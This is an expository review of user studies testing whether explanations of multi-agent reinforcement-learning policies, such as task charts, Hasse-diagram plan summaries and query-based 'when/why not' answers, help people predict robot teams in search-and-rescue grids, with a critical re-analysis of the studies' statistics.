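# Do explanations help people predict teams of AI agents? The evidence from user studies

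## What people are asked to predict about an agent team

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. It may control a robot, a vehicle or a character in a video game. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trying actions and shifting towards those that earn more of a numerical reward. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) defines the multi-agent version as the search for optimal policies for two or more artificial agents in a shared environment. An agent team is a group of agents that act together towards a shared goal, with or without people among them.

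A learned policy is often stored in the weights of a neural network, which people cannot read. Researchers in explainable AI try to put such policies into a form people can use, and a small part of the field deals with teams of agents. Experiments in this area test whether people who have seen an explanation can predict what the agents will do, or can work better with them.

### A search-and-rescue team

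*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a small grid on which one aerial robot and two ground robots have three jobs. Rescuing a victim takes the aerial robot and a ground robot, and removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight a fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

If a single robot could do the whole task alone, an observer would need to know its situation and its policy to predict its next action. In the team, an aerial robot that has reached the victim cannot carry out the rescue until a ground robot arrives, so the prediction also depends on where the ground robots are and what their policies make them do next.

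The order of the tasks is also hard to predict. An observer can work out from the map that the team must remove the obstacle before anyone can reach the fire. But the rules don't settle whether the team rescues the victim before or after removing the obstacle. It can't do both at once, because removing the obstacle takes both ground robots and rescuing the victim takes one of them. The order depends on what the robots happened to learn, so someone who knew every rule of the task could still guess it wrong. In the trained team, the most probable sequence was that the aerial robot and the second ground robot rescued the victim, the two ground robots then removed the obstacle, and the aerial robot put out the fire.

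Each added robot also multiplies the number of possible situations and joint actions. A joint policy takes the situation of all the robots together and gives a probability for each combination of their actions. Herrmann and Abel give the example of three robots with six possible actions each, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions at every moment. A fourth robot would make it 1,296 (calculated here). Boggess and colleagues describe each robot's situation with six yes-or-no facts, which record whether it has detected and whether it has completed each of the three jobs. That allows 64 descriptions of one robot, 262,144 of three robots and nearly 17 million of four (calculated here, not figures from the paper).

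Most of those combinations never come up. Boggess and colleagues ran the trained team of three and recorded 63 joint situations and 577 transitions between them. A team of four produced 732 situations, and a team of five produced 839. Exponential growth is therefore an upper limit, and a trained team may stay far below it. But even 577 transitions are far more than anyone will read through, so the explanations have to leave things out.

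In this first version, a single joint policy covers the whole team. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) studied teams in which each robot has its own policy and, in the search-and-rescue grid, perceives only the neighbouring cells. The robots share no clock, so when two of them finish separate jobs, their records may not show which job came first. The order may also change from one run to the next. An accurate explanation is therefore sometimes limited to which jobs *may* need to come earlier, whereas for a centrally controlled team it could specify which jobs *must*. People predicting the team's behaviour then have to distinguish what is certain from what is only possible.

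### What the participants see

The explanations in these experiments come in four main forms.

A policy summary shows what the team usually does over a whole task. For the 2022 search-and-rescue team, it is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage. Two robots with the same job in the same column are working together. The chart shows only the most probable course of events, so a reader can't learn from it what the aerial robot does if its partner is late. An animation of the same course of events is also a policy summary. For the decentralised teams of 2025, the summary covers the three most frequent plans. It gives the likelihood of each plan and lists which robots do which jobs and which jobs must come before others.

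A query-based explanation answers one question about the team. A program generates the answer by comparing the situations in which the robots do something with those in which they do not. Boggess and colleagues cover three kinds of question: when certain robots do something, why they do not do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. For example, one answer is that robot III rescues victim A when it and either robot I or robot II detect the victim.

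Status explanations are much shorter, usually a few words, and describe what an agent is doing or intends to do at that moment. They change as the task goes on. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) generate them from an agent that first selects one of twelve small jobs, such as picking up an onion, and then the movements to carry it out. Participants read the message or hear it spoken. The agent selects again at every time step and has no longer plan, so the message describes only its current intention, which may change at the next step. A person who assumes the agent will stick to that intention will sometimes predict wrongly, even when the message was accurate.

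A decision-tree explanation is a diagram of the conditions an agent checks before it chooses each action. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) displayed such trees on the participant's screen and highlighted the branch the robot was following. Each tree was small, with two levels of conditions and four possible outcomes. Unlike a status phrase, the tree shows everything the policy uses, including what the robot would do if conditions changed. However, someone has to read it, possibly while doing something else.

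### Watching a team and working in one

In some studies, people observe a team from outside and answer questions about it. The 116 participants in Boggess and colleagues' 2022 study completed an online survey, with bonus payments for correct answers. One question showed them a chart or an animation and asked which robots are required to remove an obstacle. Another gave them a written explanation and a map, and asked whether a certain robot rescues the victim in the situation shown. Participants could read the first answer off the chart, but the second question required them to apply a rule to a situation, which is closer to what most people mean by predicting. A system's simulatability is how well a person can work out what it will do from what they know of it, and researchers disagree about how much a correct answer proves.

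In the other family of studies, the person is part of the team. Paleja and colleagues had participants build a house in Minecraft while a robot gathered materials and crafted some of the parts. Participants could not send the robot messages and had to work out its habits during play. This is called ad hoc teaming, which means working with a teammate one has not trained with and whose habits one does not know. Fernandes and Sardinha used Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent make soup in a shared kitchen. Each has to commit to an action without knowing what the other is choosing at that moment. Researchers don't ask participants for predictions in such a game, but a participant who goes for the onion that the agent is about to pick up wastes the team's time.

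*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) makes a similar distinction between explanations for debugging and explanations for teaming, and lists measures for each. For debugging, the paper suggests asking people for an agent's next action, overall goal or next sub-goal, or for the change in the situation that would make it act differently. Next actions are easy to check, but they are sometimes easy to guess and reveal little about a task that runs to hundreds of steps. For teaming, the measures include the score, the time taken and how often teammates get in each other's way.

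The families also differ in how much attention participants can give the explanation. Survey participants have nothing else to look at, while those working in a kitchen or on a building site must also attend to the job. Some studies don't fit neatly into either family, though. In a separate experiment, Paleja and colleagues had people watch about ten minutes of play and stopped it every two minutes to ask what was going on, so they could test awareness without disturbing anyone's work.

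### From the explanation to the team's result

For an explanation to help a team, several things have to go right:

1. The explanation matches the agents, that is, they actually do what it leads a reader to expect. The measure of this is fidelity.
2. A person can predict the agents from it.
3. The person keeps track of the agents while the task is running. Psychologists speak of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the current situation, comprehending it, and projecting what comes next.
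4. The team does better, for instance by finishing sooner or scoring higher.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesized a similar chain for AI systems in general. Good and satisfying explanations would give users a good mental model (their understanding of how the system works), and that model would lead to appropriate trust and good performance. They proposed separate measures for each part so that others could test the hypothesis.

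Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A complete list of the search-and-rescue team's 577 transitions would match the robots' behaviour very closely but help almost nobody predict it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) mentions earlier work on image tasks that found no clear link between how correct an explanation was and how well people predicted from it. People who can predict agents when they have time to think may also be unable to do so while busy with other work. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared predicting a simulated AI's judgements about food with making those judgements oneself with the AI's help. Results from the prediction task did not carry over to the second task. Their AI was an adviser, not a team, so the finding is a reason for caution about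 inferring from prediction results how well people will do with an AI's help, but it is not direct evidence about teams. Someone may also follow a teammate's actions perfectly and gain nothing, because a different part of the job is slowing them down.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that people can complete a team task without any explanation, so a high score is weak evidence that they understood the agents. A researcher who wants to know why a team improved has to measure the steps between the explanation and the score, including whether people understood the agents.

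The list of prediction tasks excludes explanation ratings, which are the scores participants give for satisfaction, completeness, trust and similar qualities. These ratings measure what people think of an explanation, and experiments are needed to test whether people can do more with the explanations they rate highly.

### How the experiments compare explanations

In a within-subject design, every participant tries every kind of explanation, and the researchers compare each person's results across them. This removes the differences between quick and slow people, so a modest number of participants can be enough. The weakness is that people learn as they go, which Boggess and colleagues addressed in 2022 by counterbalancing. Some participants answered the first questions from charts and the remaining questions from animations, and the others did the reverse.

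In a between-subject design, each participant is tested under only one condition. Fernandes and Sardinha used this design in their cooking game. It suits studies of work with a teammate, because a person who learned an agent's habits under one condition would carry that knowledge into the next. It needs more participants, because chance may put the better players in one group. Buçinca and colleagues combined between-subject and within-subject designs. Separate groups worked without AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and explanations, and people in the last group saw two kinds of explanation in turn.

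What an explanation is compared with matters at least as much. Paleja and colleagues included a control condition with no explanation, but participants in it could still see the robot's own view of the game, so the comparison measures what an explanation adds to watching. Boggess and colleagues compared charts with animations in 2022, and one method of answering queries with another. Those comparisons can show which option is better, but not whether either is better than no explanation.

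The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations made no difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to find a significant result by chance. If the explanations made no difference, a study that tested seven independent ratings at 0.05 would still find at least one significant result about 30 per cent of the time. Some researchers therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests.

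The effect size d measures how large a difference is, which statistical significance does not. It is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, eight volunteers rated good explanations at 42.75 on average and deliberately bad ones at 30.00. With a calculated spread of about 8.5 points, d is 1.5, which is very large, yet the p-value was only below 0.08. Effect sizes from different study designs can be hard to compare, because in within-subject studies some researchers divide by the spread of the per-person differences, which can make d considerably larger.

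A result that misses the significance threshold doesn't prove that an explanation had no effect. Fernandes and Sardinha split 38 participants among text, speech and no explanation, or about 13 per group if the split was even. With groups that small, the true difference between two of them would need a d of roughly 1.1 to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. This figure is calculated from the group sizes, without correcting for multiple tests.

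## Answering questions from a summary of what the team does

Boggess and colleagues have run two experiments on how well people answer questions from a policy summary. The first, in 2022, compared a task chart with an animation of the same run. The second, which they posted in November 2025 and published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, involved robots that each have their own policy. It compared a summary of the whole team with a separate graph for each robot.

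### From recorded runs to a task chart

The program that draws the 2022 chart uses records of the trained team at work. It describes each situation by the six yes-or-no facts per robot and counts how often one situation led to another. In an invented example, if the robots were in one situation 50 times and moved to a particular next situation 40 of those times, that transition gets a probability of 0.8.

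The program then looks for the most probable path from the start to the point where all tasks are complete. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions, so a path with three transitions at 0.9 each (0.73 overall) is more probable than one with two at 0.8 each (0.64). The program gives each transition a length equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable one. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can then find it.

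Finally, the program follows the path and records which robots complete a task at each step. If two robots complete the same task at the same step, it counts them as having worked together. It leaves out steps at which no robot completes a task, which makes the chart very short. For a simulated warehouse with 19 robots, Boggess and colleagues got a path of 15 situations and a chart with only two columns.

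The most probable path may still be improbable. The path for the three-robot rescue team has eight situations and so seven transitions. If each transition had a probability of 0.8, the team would follow the whole path in only about 21% of runs (calculated here). The most probable path also may not show the most probable order of tasks, because several paths can share the same order. Suppose the robots rescue the victim first on one path with a probability of 0.3, and remove the obstacle first on two other paths with a probability of 0.25 each. The chart would show the victim being rescued first, although the robots remove the obstacle first in at least half of the runs.

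### Charts against animations

Boggess and colleagues recruited the 116 participants through university mailing lists. All were fluent English speakers over 18, and 107 were under 35. The survey included attention checks. Every participant answered the same four questions, two from charts and two from animations, about robots in grids of 3 × 6 and 6 × 6 cells. The sample question about which robots are required to remove an obstacle had seven possible answers, one for each robot and each combination of robots.

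Participants answered an average of 1.8 of the 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Boggess and colleagues report an effect size of d = 1.5 and p ≤ 0.01, though they seem to have treated each answer, rather than each participant, as a separate case in their test. If both questions had seven options, guessing would give about 0.3 correct answers on average (calculated here), so people did learn something from the animation.

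The chart and the animation show the same path, so the chart's advantage can't come from a closer match to the robots' behaviour. Most likely, the chart helps because readers can see at a glance which robots have the same task in the same column, while viewers of the animation have to notice and remember which robots are at the obstacle when it disappears. Boggess and colleagues suggest that watching an animation takes longer and gives less information. The claim about time is a guess, since they measured correct answers and ratings but not time.

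The sample question also suits the chart particularly well because it is about which robots work together on a task, which the rows and columns record. The chart doesn't show the robots' routes, so a question about which way a robot goes around the wall would probably have favoured the animation. The result is good evidence that charts are better for questions about who does what, but weak evidence about other kinds of question.

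Even for those questions, a single run shows only which robots did a task, and the question was which robots are required. In the three-robot example, the two are the same for the obstacle, because removing it always takes both ground robots. They differ for the victim, because the chart shows the second ground robot helping the aerial robot, but the first ground robot could have helped instead. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude from the chart that the rescue requires the second ground robot.

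At the end of each trial, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for understanding, satisfaction, detail, completeness, actionability, reliability and trust, using statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues. Charts scored significantly higher than animations only on completeness (p ≤ 0.02), which the survey defined as providing all the information needed to answer the questions. Charts averaged close to 4 on every statement, but animations scored slightly higher on understanding, reliability and trust. Boggess and colleagues think this may be because people liked watching the robots move.

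The result for actionability is more surprising. Participants answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart, but their ratings of whether the explanations helped them know how to answer did not differ significantly between the two formats. With 116 people rating both formats, the study had a good chance of detecting a fairly small difference, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the per-person differences. That figure was calculated for this report and assumes a paired t-test, which is only roughly comparable to the test used in the study.

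### Combining the robots' separate records

A chart with numbered columns can only be drawn if the order of tasks is known, and that order may not be clear from the separate records of decentralised robots. In the 2025 study, Boggess and colleagues therefore combined the records into a Hasse diagram, in which arrows connect only tasks whose order is known.

Take an invented run with three robots and four tasks, in a grid where nothing blocks the way to the fire. Their records are:

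- Robot 1: fight the fire, remove the obstacle
- Robot 2: rescue the victim, remove the obstacle, check the stairs
- Robot 3: rescue the victim, check the stairs

The program begins with robot 1 and draws an arrow from the fire to the obstacle. Robot 2's record adds the victim and the stairs, with arrows from the victim to the obstacle and from the obstacle to the stairs. The obstacle is already in the diagram, so the program writes robot 2's name next to robot 1's, which shows that they removed it together. Robot 3's record adds its name to the victim and the stairs, and an arrow from one to the other. In the last step the program deletes that arrow, because the path from the victim through the obstacle to the stairs already implies it. This leaves the following:

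| Task | Robots | Comes directly after |
|---|---|---|
| Fight the fire | 1 | nothing |
| Rescue the victim | 2 and 3 | nothing |
| Remove the obstacle | 1 and 2 | fire and victim |
| Check the stairs | 2 and 3 | obstacle |

No arrows lead from the fire to the victim or back, so either could have come first. The victim must come before the stairs, but a reader has to combine two rules to see this. Boggess and colleagues prove that a diagram built this way never reverses the order in any robot's record, and that each robot's whole record appears along some path through it.

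The proof applies to one run at a time, and the next run may produce a different diagram. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the three most frequent plans would cover only 3% of the runs (calculated here). The number of arrows per diagram took only six different values, which Boggess and colleagues take as a sign of underlying regularity. But two diagrams with the same number of arrows can assign the tasks to different robots or put them in a different order, so the number of arrows doesn't help someone predict what the team will do next.

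### How separate graphs can mislead

Boggess and colleagues found no existing method for summarizing such teams, so they adapted one that other researchers had designed for single agents. It produces a graph for each robot that shows every task sequence the robot followed in 100 runs and the probability of each. Participants saw these graphs side by side, with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted.

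A reader can still misjudge what the team will do even if every one of these graphs is accurate. In an invented example, two robots each do one task, and the team has four possible plans. With robot 1's task listed first, the plans are (fire, victim) with a probability of 0.2, (fire, obstacle) with 0.2, (victim, fire) with 0.3 and (obstacle, fire) with 0.3. The table gives the probability of every combination.

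| | Robot 2: fire | Robot 2: victim | Robot 2: obstacle | Robot 1's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: fire** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Robot 1: victim** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Robot 1: obstacle** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Robot 2's total** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

A graph of robot 1 alone shows only the totals in the last column, and a graph of robot 2 alone shows only the totals in the bottom row. Fighting the fire is the most likely task in both graphs, with a probability of 0.4 for robot 1 and 0.6 for robot 2. Someone who looks at the two highlighted tasks will expect the robots to fight the fire together, which they never do.

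Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help. It gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both robots at the fire, which is higher than the figure for any other combination. But the graphs don't show whether one robot's choice of task depends on the other's. Two robots that chose their tasks independently could have exactly the same graphs, and they would fight the fire together in 24% of runs. In a doctoral summary, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess (2025) warns that combining information from separate agents may "produce behaviors that do not exist".

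A summary made of whole plans avoids this error, because every plan in it comes from an actual run. But if it lists only the three most frequent plans, it must leave out either (fire, victim) or (fire, obstacle). A reader may then think the missing plan is impossible, although the team follows it in a fifth of all runs.

### Whole plans against separate graphs

Twenty people took part in the 2025 comparison, again recruited through university mailing lists, with an average age of 22.55. They saw the three-plan summary that Boggess and colleagues derived from the Hasse diagrams, not the diagrams themselves. The summary included a table of assignments and written ordering rules, and marked the most likely plan in red.

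Each participant used both methods, in an order set by random assignment, and had a short tutorial before each. For each method there were two summaries with three questions each. The questions were of three types:

- *Assignment*: can a certain robot or group of robots complete a certain task?
- *Likelihood*: which robots are most likely to complete it?
- *Order*: must one task always come before another?

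Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly (71%) with the whole plans and 3.1 (52%) with the separate graphs. The difference was large (d = 0.96, p ≤ 0.01). This effect size appears to be based on the spread of the differences between each person's two scores. If it were based on the spread of the scores themselves, d would be about 1.2 (calculated here from the reported averages and spreads), which is also large.

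Guessing could account for most of the score with the separate graphs. If the four assignment and order questions were yes-or-no questions, a person who guessed would get two of them right on average, and perhaps a fraction of a point from the likelihood questions. By that estimate, people answered less than one more question correctly with the separate graphs than they would have by guessing, and about two more with the whole plans.

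Boggess and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. Readers of the separate graphs have to do the demanding work of comparing them to see who cooperates, and the highlighted sequences may not fit together. If the second reason mattered most, the gap should be widest on the likelihood questions. The paper reports only the total for all three question types, so we can't check whether it is.

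People took about the same time with both methods, and they were faster with the whole plans on some questions, such as those about likelihood. The higher accuracy therefore did not come from spending more time.

The ratings followed the same pattern as in 2022. The whole plans scored slightly higher on completeness (p at most 0.04), and the other six ratings showed no significant difference. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants were familiar with the flowchart style of the separate graphs. Participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly before they gave their ratings. This should have favored the method with which most people had done better, which makes the small difference in ratings more striking. However, with only 20 people, a paired test would often miss a difference smaller than about two thirds of the spread in the per-person differences (calculated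 here), so the study could have missed moderate differences in the other six ratings.

Neither completeness result would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven ratings, which lowers the threshold to about 0.007. But without the correction, the second study found a significant difference on the same rating and in the same direction as the 2022 study. If there were no real difference, the chance of that happening in the second study would have been about one in forty. A small real effect on perceived completeness is therefore more plausible than chance.

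### How far the results extend

Both samples consisted mostly of young adults recruited through university mailing lists, and the robots moved on small grids and had only a few tasks. People who supervise real rescue robots would know more about the work and have less time to study a table.

The small number of questions is probably a bigger limitation than the choice of participants. In the 2022 study, each person answered two questions per format, all from the same set of four. Adding participants would make the averages for those four questions more precise, but it would not test whether the result holds for other questions. The 2025 study had six questions per method, all about who does what and in which order, which is exactly what the whole-plan summary was designed to show.

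Both studies also compared a new method with an alternative prepared by the same researchers. In the 2025 study they had little choice, because they knew of no other method for decentralised teams. But their summary differed from the separate graphs in several ways at once. It covered the whole team, was much shorter, and used a table and written rules instead of a graph. A plain list of the three most frequent runs, with no ordering rules, would have been a harder test, because it would also have shown which robots work together. Without such a comparison, the 2025 result supports showing people plans for the whole team, but it doesn't show that the Hasse diagram itself helped.

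Boggess mentions another experiment, in which people viewed summaries of decentralised teams in augmented reality. She writes that performance and satisfaction improved, but gives no figures.

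## Predicting the team from answers to when, why not and what questions

Query-based explanations can answer questions that a policy summary is little help with, such as what happens if a ground robot arrives late. Boggess, Kraus and Feng tested these explanations on people in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and each time participants answered far more questions correctly with the new method than with an older one. But much of that advantage depends on how little information the older method gave them.

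### From recorded situations to a sentence

The 2022 method extends one that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017 for single robots. It uses the same records of the trained team as the task chart. To answer "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the program separates the recorded situations in which the aerial robot takes the rescue action from those in which it doesn't. It then looks for the shortest logical condition that holds in every situation of the first group and in none of the second, and puts that condition into a ready-made sentence.

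The program searches using the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way of shortening logical formulas. A simplified example needs only three facts, which record whether each robot detects the victim.

| Aerial robot detects the victim | Ground robot 1 does | Ground robot 2 does | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
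| no | yes or no | yes or no | no |

The first two rows differ only in what ground robot 2 detects, and the rescue happens in both, so the algorithm drops that detail and merges the rows into "the aerial robot and ground robot 1 detect the victim". The first and third rows merge in the same way into "the aerial robot and ground robot 2 detect the victim". Nothing else can be merged, so the answer is these two conditions joined by "or".

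For a "why not" question, the program compares the situation the person asks about with all those where the robots do take the action, and reports the differences. For a "what" question, it only has to collect the situations that fit the description and look up what the robots do in them.

The real records contain 18 facts for a team of three robots. With this many facts, the computation can be slow, because the worst-case amount of work roughly triples with each additional fact. The records also cover only 63 of the 262,144 possible descriptions of the team, so a short condition may separate the two groups by coincidence, even if it has nothing to do with the rescue.

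Boggess and colleagues dealt with both by adding a relevance filter. They tell the program which robots can take part in a task, which facts matter for it and which combinations of robots are enough to complete it. For the rescue, the filter keeps all three robots but reduces the facts from 18 to 6, because it keeps only whether each robot has detected the victim and whether it has completed the rescue. With the filter, a situation now belongs to the first group only if the aerial robot and a ground robot both take the rescue action.

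With three robots, the filter cut the time for a "when" answer from 72.4 to 1.2 milliseconds. With four, the unfiltered program had not finished after an hour, while the filtered one took 31.4 milliseconds. The filter did not always shorten the answers. For three robots, the "when" answer had four conditions with or without the filter, and for five robots the filtered answer had ten.

### The same questions with and without the filter

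Boggess and colleagues give an example for each type of question, reworded here:

| Question | Answer without the filter | Answer with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| When does the aerial robot rescue the victim? | When it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the obstacle | When it and ground robot 1 both detect the victim, or when it and ground robot 2 both do |
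| Why don't the ground robots remove the obstacle in this situation? | Ground robot 1 doesn't detect the obstacle | Ground robot 1 doesn't detect the obstacle, and neither does ground robot 2 |
| What does the aerial robot do when it detects the victim? | It can rescue the victim, move or wait | Most likely, it rescues the victim |

The unfiltered "when" answer is misleading. Simplified, it means the aerial robot rescues the victim whenever it detects the victim, unless ground robot 1 detects the fire and the obstacle at the same time. Anyone who applies this to a map with the aerial robot alone beside the victim will predict a rescue that can't happen.

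Without the filter, the answer may still accurately describe when the aerial robot tries to rescue the victim, but most readers want to know when it succeeds. The program looks for situations in which the robot takes the rescue action, and the robot can presumably take that action without a partner and fail.

With the filter, the reader learns that the aerial robot needs a partner. The researchers had supplied this as a rule of the task, so the program did not discover it in the team's behaviour, and someone who had read the rules would already know it. The answer also leaves out the team's learned habit of using ground robot 2 as the usual partner.

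The filtered "why not" answer is also incomplete. It correctly states that neither ground robot detects the obstacle, but a reader can't tell from this that removing the obstacle takes both robots.

### The 2022 trials

The 116 people who compared charts with animations also answered twelve questions from written explanations, six with the filter and six without. Each set of six had two questions of each type. For the "when" questions, participants applied a written rule to a map, as described above. For a "why not" question, they read why two robots didn't remove an obstacle on one map and predicted whether the robots would do so on another.

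Participants answered an average of 5.2 of the 6 questions correctly with the filter and 2.3 without it, an effect size of d = 2.0. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales (p ≤ 0.01 for each), and the differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. For these ratings, Boggess and colleagues report effect sizes (r, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 large) of about 0.5 for satisfaction and actionability, 0.4 for completeness, 0.3 for understanding, and 0.2 for detail, reliability and trust.

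Boggess and colleagues attribute the results to shorter explanations with better information about cooperation. The trials did not separate the effect of length from the effect of information. The example "when" answers have the same number of conditions with and without the filter, so the information about cooperation was probably more important, at least for that type of question.

The score of 2.3 is about what people would get by guessing. In the sample screens, the "when" and "why not" questions have two options, yes and no, while the "what" question has six, including "I don't know". If all the questions had these formats, someone guessing would on average get half of the four yes-or-no questions and a sixth of the other two right, or 2.3 in total (calculated here). Guessing would also give a spread of about 1.1 between participants, close to the 1.0 that Boggess and colleagues report.

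That doesn't prove that people were guessing. Someone who consistently applied the misleading rule about the fire and the obstacle would be right on some maps and wrong on others, and could get a similar score. Scores for each type of question would help to distinguish these two possibilities, but the paper gives only the total. Either way, the 2022 trials compared good answers with answers that let people predict almost nothing.

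### Counting people or counting answers

The 2022 study's statistics are flawed for both the query trials and the comparison of charts with animations. Boggess and colleagues say they used a paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores. The test's degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of cases analyzed, should be 115, one fewer than the number of people. They report 462 for the charts and animations and 1,390 for the queries.

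Those degrees of freedom match the number of answers. The 116 participants gave 464 answers about charts and animations and 1,392 about queries, and an unpaired t-test, which compares two separate groups, has two fewer degrees of freedom than cases. Boggess and colleagues therefore appear to have used an unpaired test and treated every answer as a separate case. For the queries, the test statistic t, which is the difference between the averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, supports this. Counting all 1,392 answers separately gives a t of about 21.5 (calculated here), close to the reported 21.1. For the charts, the same calculation gives about 12, not the reported 15.8, so only the degrees of freedom match.

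The mistake matters because answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who misunderstands the instructions may get all six questions wrong, and counting this as six separate failures makes the result look more certain than it is.

The reported averages and standard deviations allow a rough correction. For the queries, the two sets of scores had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.0, so the standard deviation of the per-person differences is at most their sum, 2.7. With 116 people and an average difference of 2.9 questions, t is at least 2.9 ÷ (2.7 ÷ √116), or 11.6. For the charts it is at least 9.7. Both are well above the value of about 2 needed for significance.

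The reported spreads are a little suspicious. For the charts, an average of 1.8 out of 2 with a spread of 0.6 is only possible if nearly everyone got both questions right or both wrong. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the reported spreads. Scores on a fixed scale have a largest possible spread for any given average, and even with that spread, t would be about 6 and d about 1.1 in both comparisons (calculated here). The true effect sizes may be smaller than the reported ones, but they are still large.

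### Explaining why another plan would fail

The 2022 program can explain why robots don't do something in one situation. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) extends it to explain why they don't carry out a whole sequence of tasks. A person looks at the team's plan and proposes a different one, which may specify only some of the robots and tasks. The program checks whether any course of events in its records fits the proposal. If it finds none, it runs the trained team further from the points that came closest, in case the records missed one that fits.

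If there is still no match, the program finds the first task in the proposal that fails. It works out the shortest condition that distinguishes the situations where robots completed that task, reports what the proposal lacks and corrects the proposal. It then checks the corrected proposal and continues until the proposal works or no failures are left to explain.

In one example, the team fights the fire first, removes the obstacle second and rescues the victim last. The person proposes that robots I and II remove the obstacle first, robot I then rescues the victim alone, and robots II and III fight the fire last. The program reports that the team must fight the fire before removing the obstacle. After moving the fire to the front, it finds another failure and reports that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim.

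Participants read that the robots "cannot" complete such a plan, but the evidence shows only that the trained team never did so in the sampled runs. The rules of the task may make the plan impossible, or the team may never have learned it. The difference hardly matters for predicting this team, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to retrain the robots.

Boggess and colleagues recruited 88 people, with an average age of 23.9, through university mailing lists. For each question, participants saw a plan A that the robots could complete, a plan B that they couldn't, and an explanation of why plan B would fail. They then answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the robots could complete a plan C. Everyone answered four questions with the new explanations and four with explanations from an older single-agent method that the researchers had adapted. The older method explained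 only the first failure in plan B and sometimes missed that a robot needed a partner.

Participants answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with the older ones (d = 1.8, p ≤ 0.01). The test has 87 degrees of freedom, which is correct for 88 people. The effect size divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of the per-person differences. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores instead gives about 2.8 (calculated here), so the 2023 effect is not smaller than the 2022 one, even though 1.8 is below the 2022 value of 2.0.

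The score of 0.6 is surprising because it is well below chance. Picking at random from the three options would give 1.3 correct answers, and picking between "yes" and "no" would give 2. Many participants may have chosen "not sure", which was a sensible response to incomplete information but presumably earned no point. The older explanations may also have misled people, since someone who knows about only one of two failures may approve a plan that fixes that failure and repeats the other. The paper doesn't report how often people chose each option, so it is unclear whether participants recognised that they lacked information or made confident mistakes.

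The missing second failure can't fully explain the low scores. In two of the four questions, plan B had only one failure, and the older method does explain the first one. Even if all the correct answers came from those two questions, people averaged only 0.6 out of 2 on them. The older explanations had another problem, most likely that they left out the need for a partner.

Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not have answered their sample question correctly without the second part of the new explanation. A large difference on such a question is almost guaranteed as long as people read the explanation. It confirms that the extra sentence is understandable, but it is a weak test of the method.

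The new explanations received higher average ratings on all seven scales. Boggess and colleagues report significant differences for understanding, satisfaction, detail and actionability, but not for completeness, reliability or trust. These four differences were small, with r between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of them, understanding and detail, would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test, which requires a Z value of at least 1.96 in size. The reported Wilcoxon Z values were 1.6 for both, compared with 2.2 for satisfaction and 2.0 for actionability. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't judge completeness because they didn't know how many failures plan B had.

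### Conditions that must hold and conditions that may

For the decentralised robots of 2025, the program has to work from runs in which the order of some tasks is unknown. To find out when robots complete a task, it locates the task in the Hasse diagrams of many runs and checks which other tasks have a path of arrows to it or from it. It marks tasks without such a path as uncertain, because they could have come before or after. The program then looks for the shortest condition as before, treating the uncertain tasks as completed so that it doesn't overlook a possible requirement. The finished sentence uses "must" for conditions that are certain and "may" for those that are uncertain.

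In the invented run from the previous section, robots 2 and 3 rescue the victim and robot 1 fights the fire. No arrows connect the fire and the victim, so the program would report that robots 2 and 3 must both take part in the rescue and that the fire *may* need to come first. Nothing in that grid blocked either task, so the fire was irrelevant to the rescue. "May" means only that the records don't show whether the fire must come first, not that it probably does.

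In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, the "when" answers had nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. The method fails if the robots work too independently. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program listed 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, so nobody could predict much from its answer.

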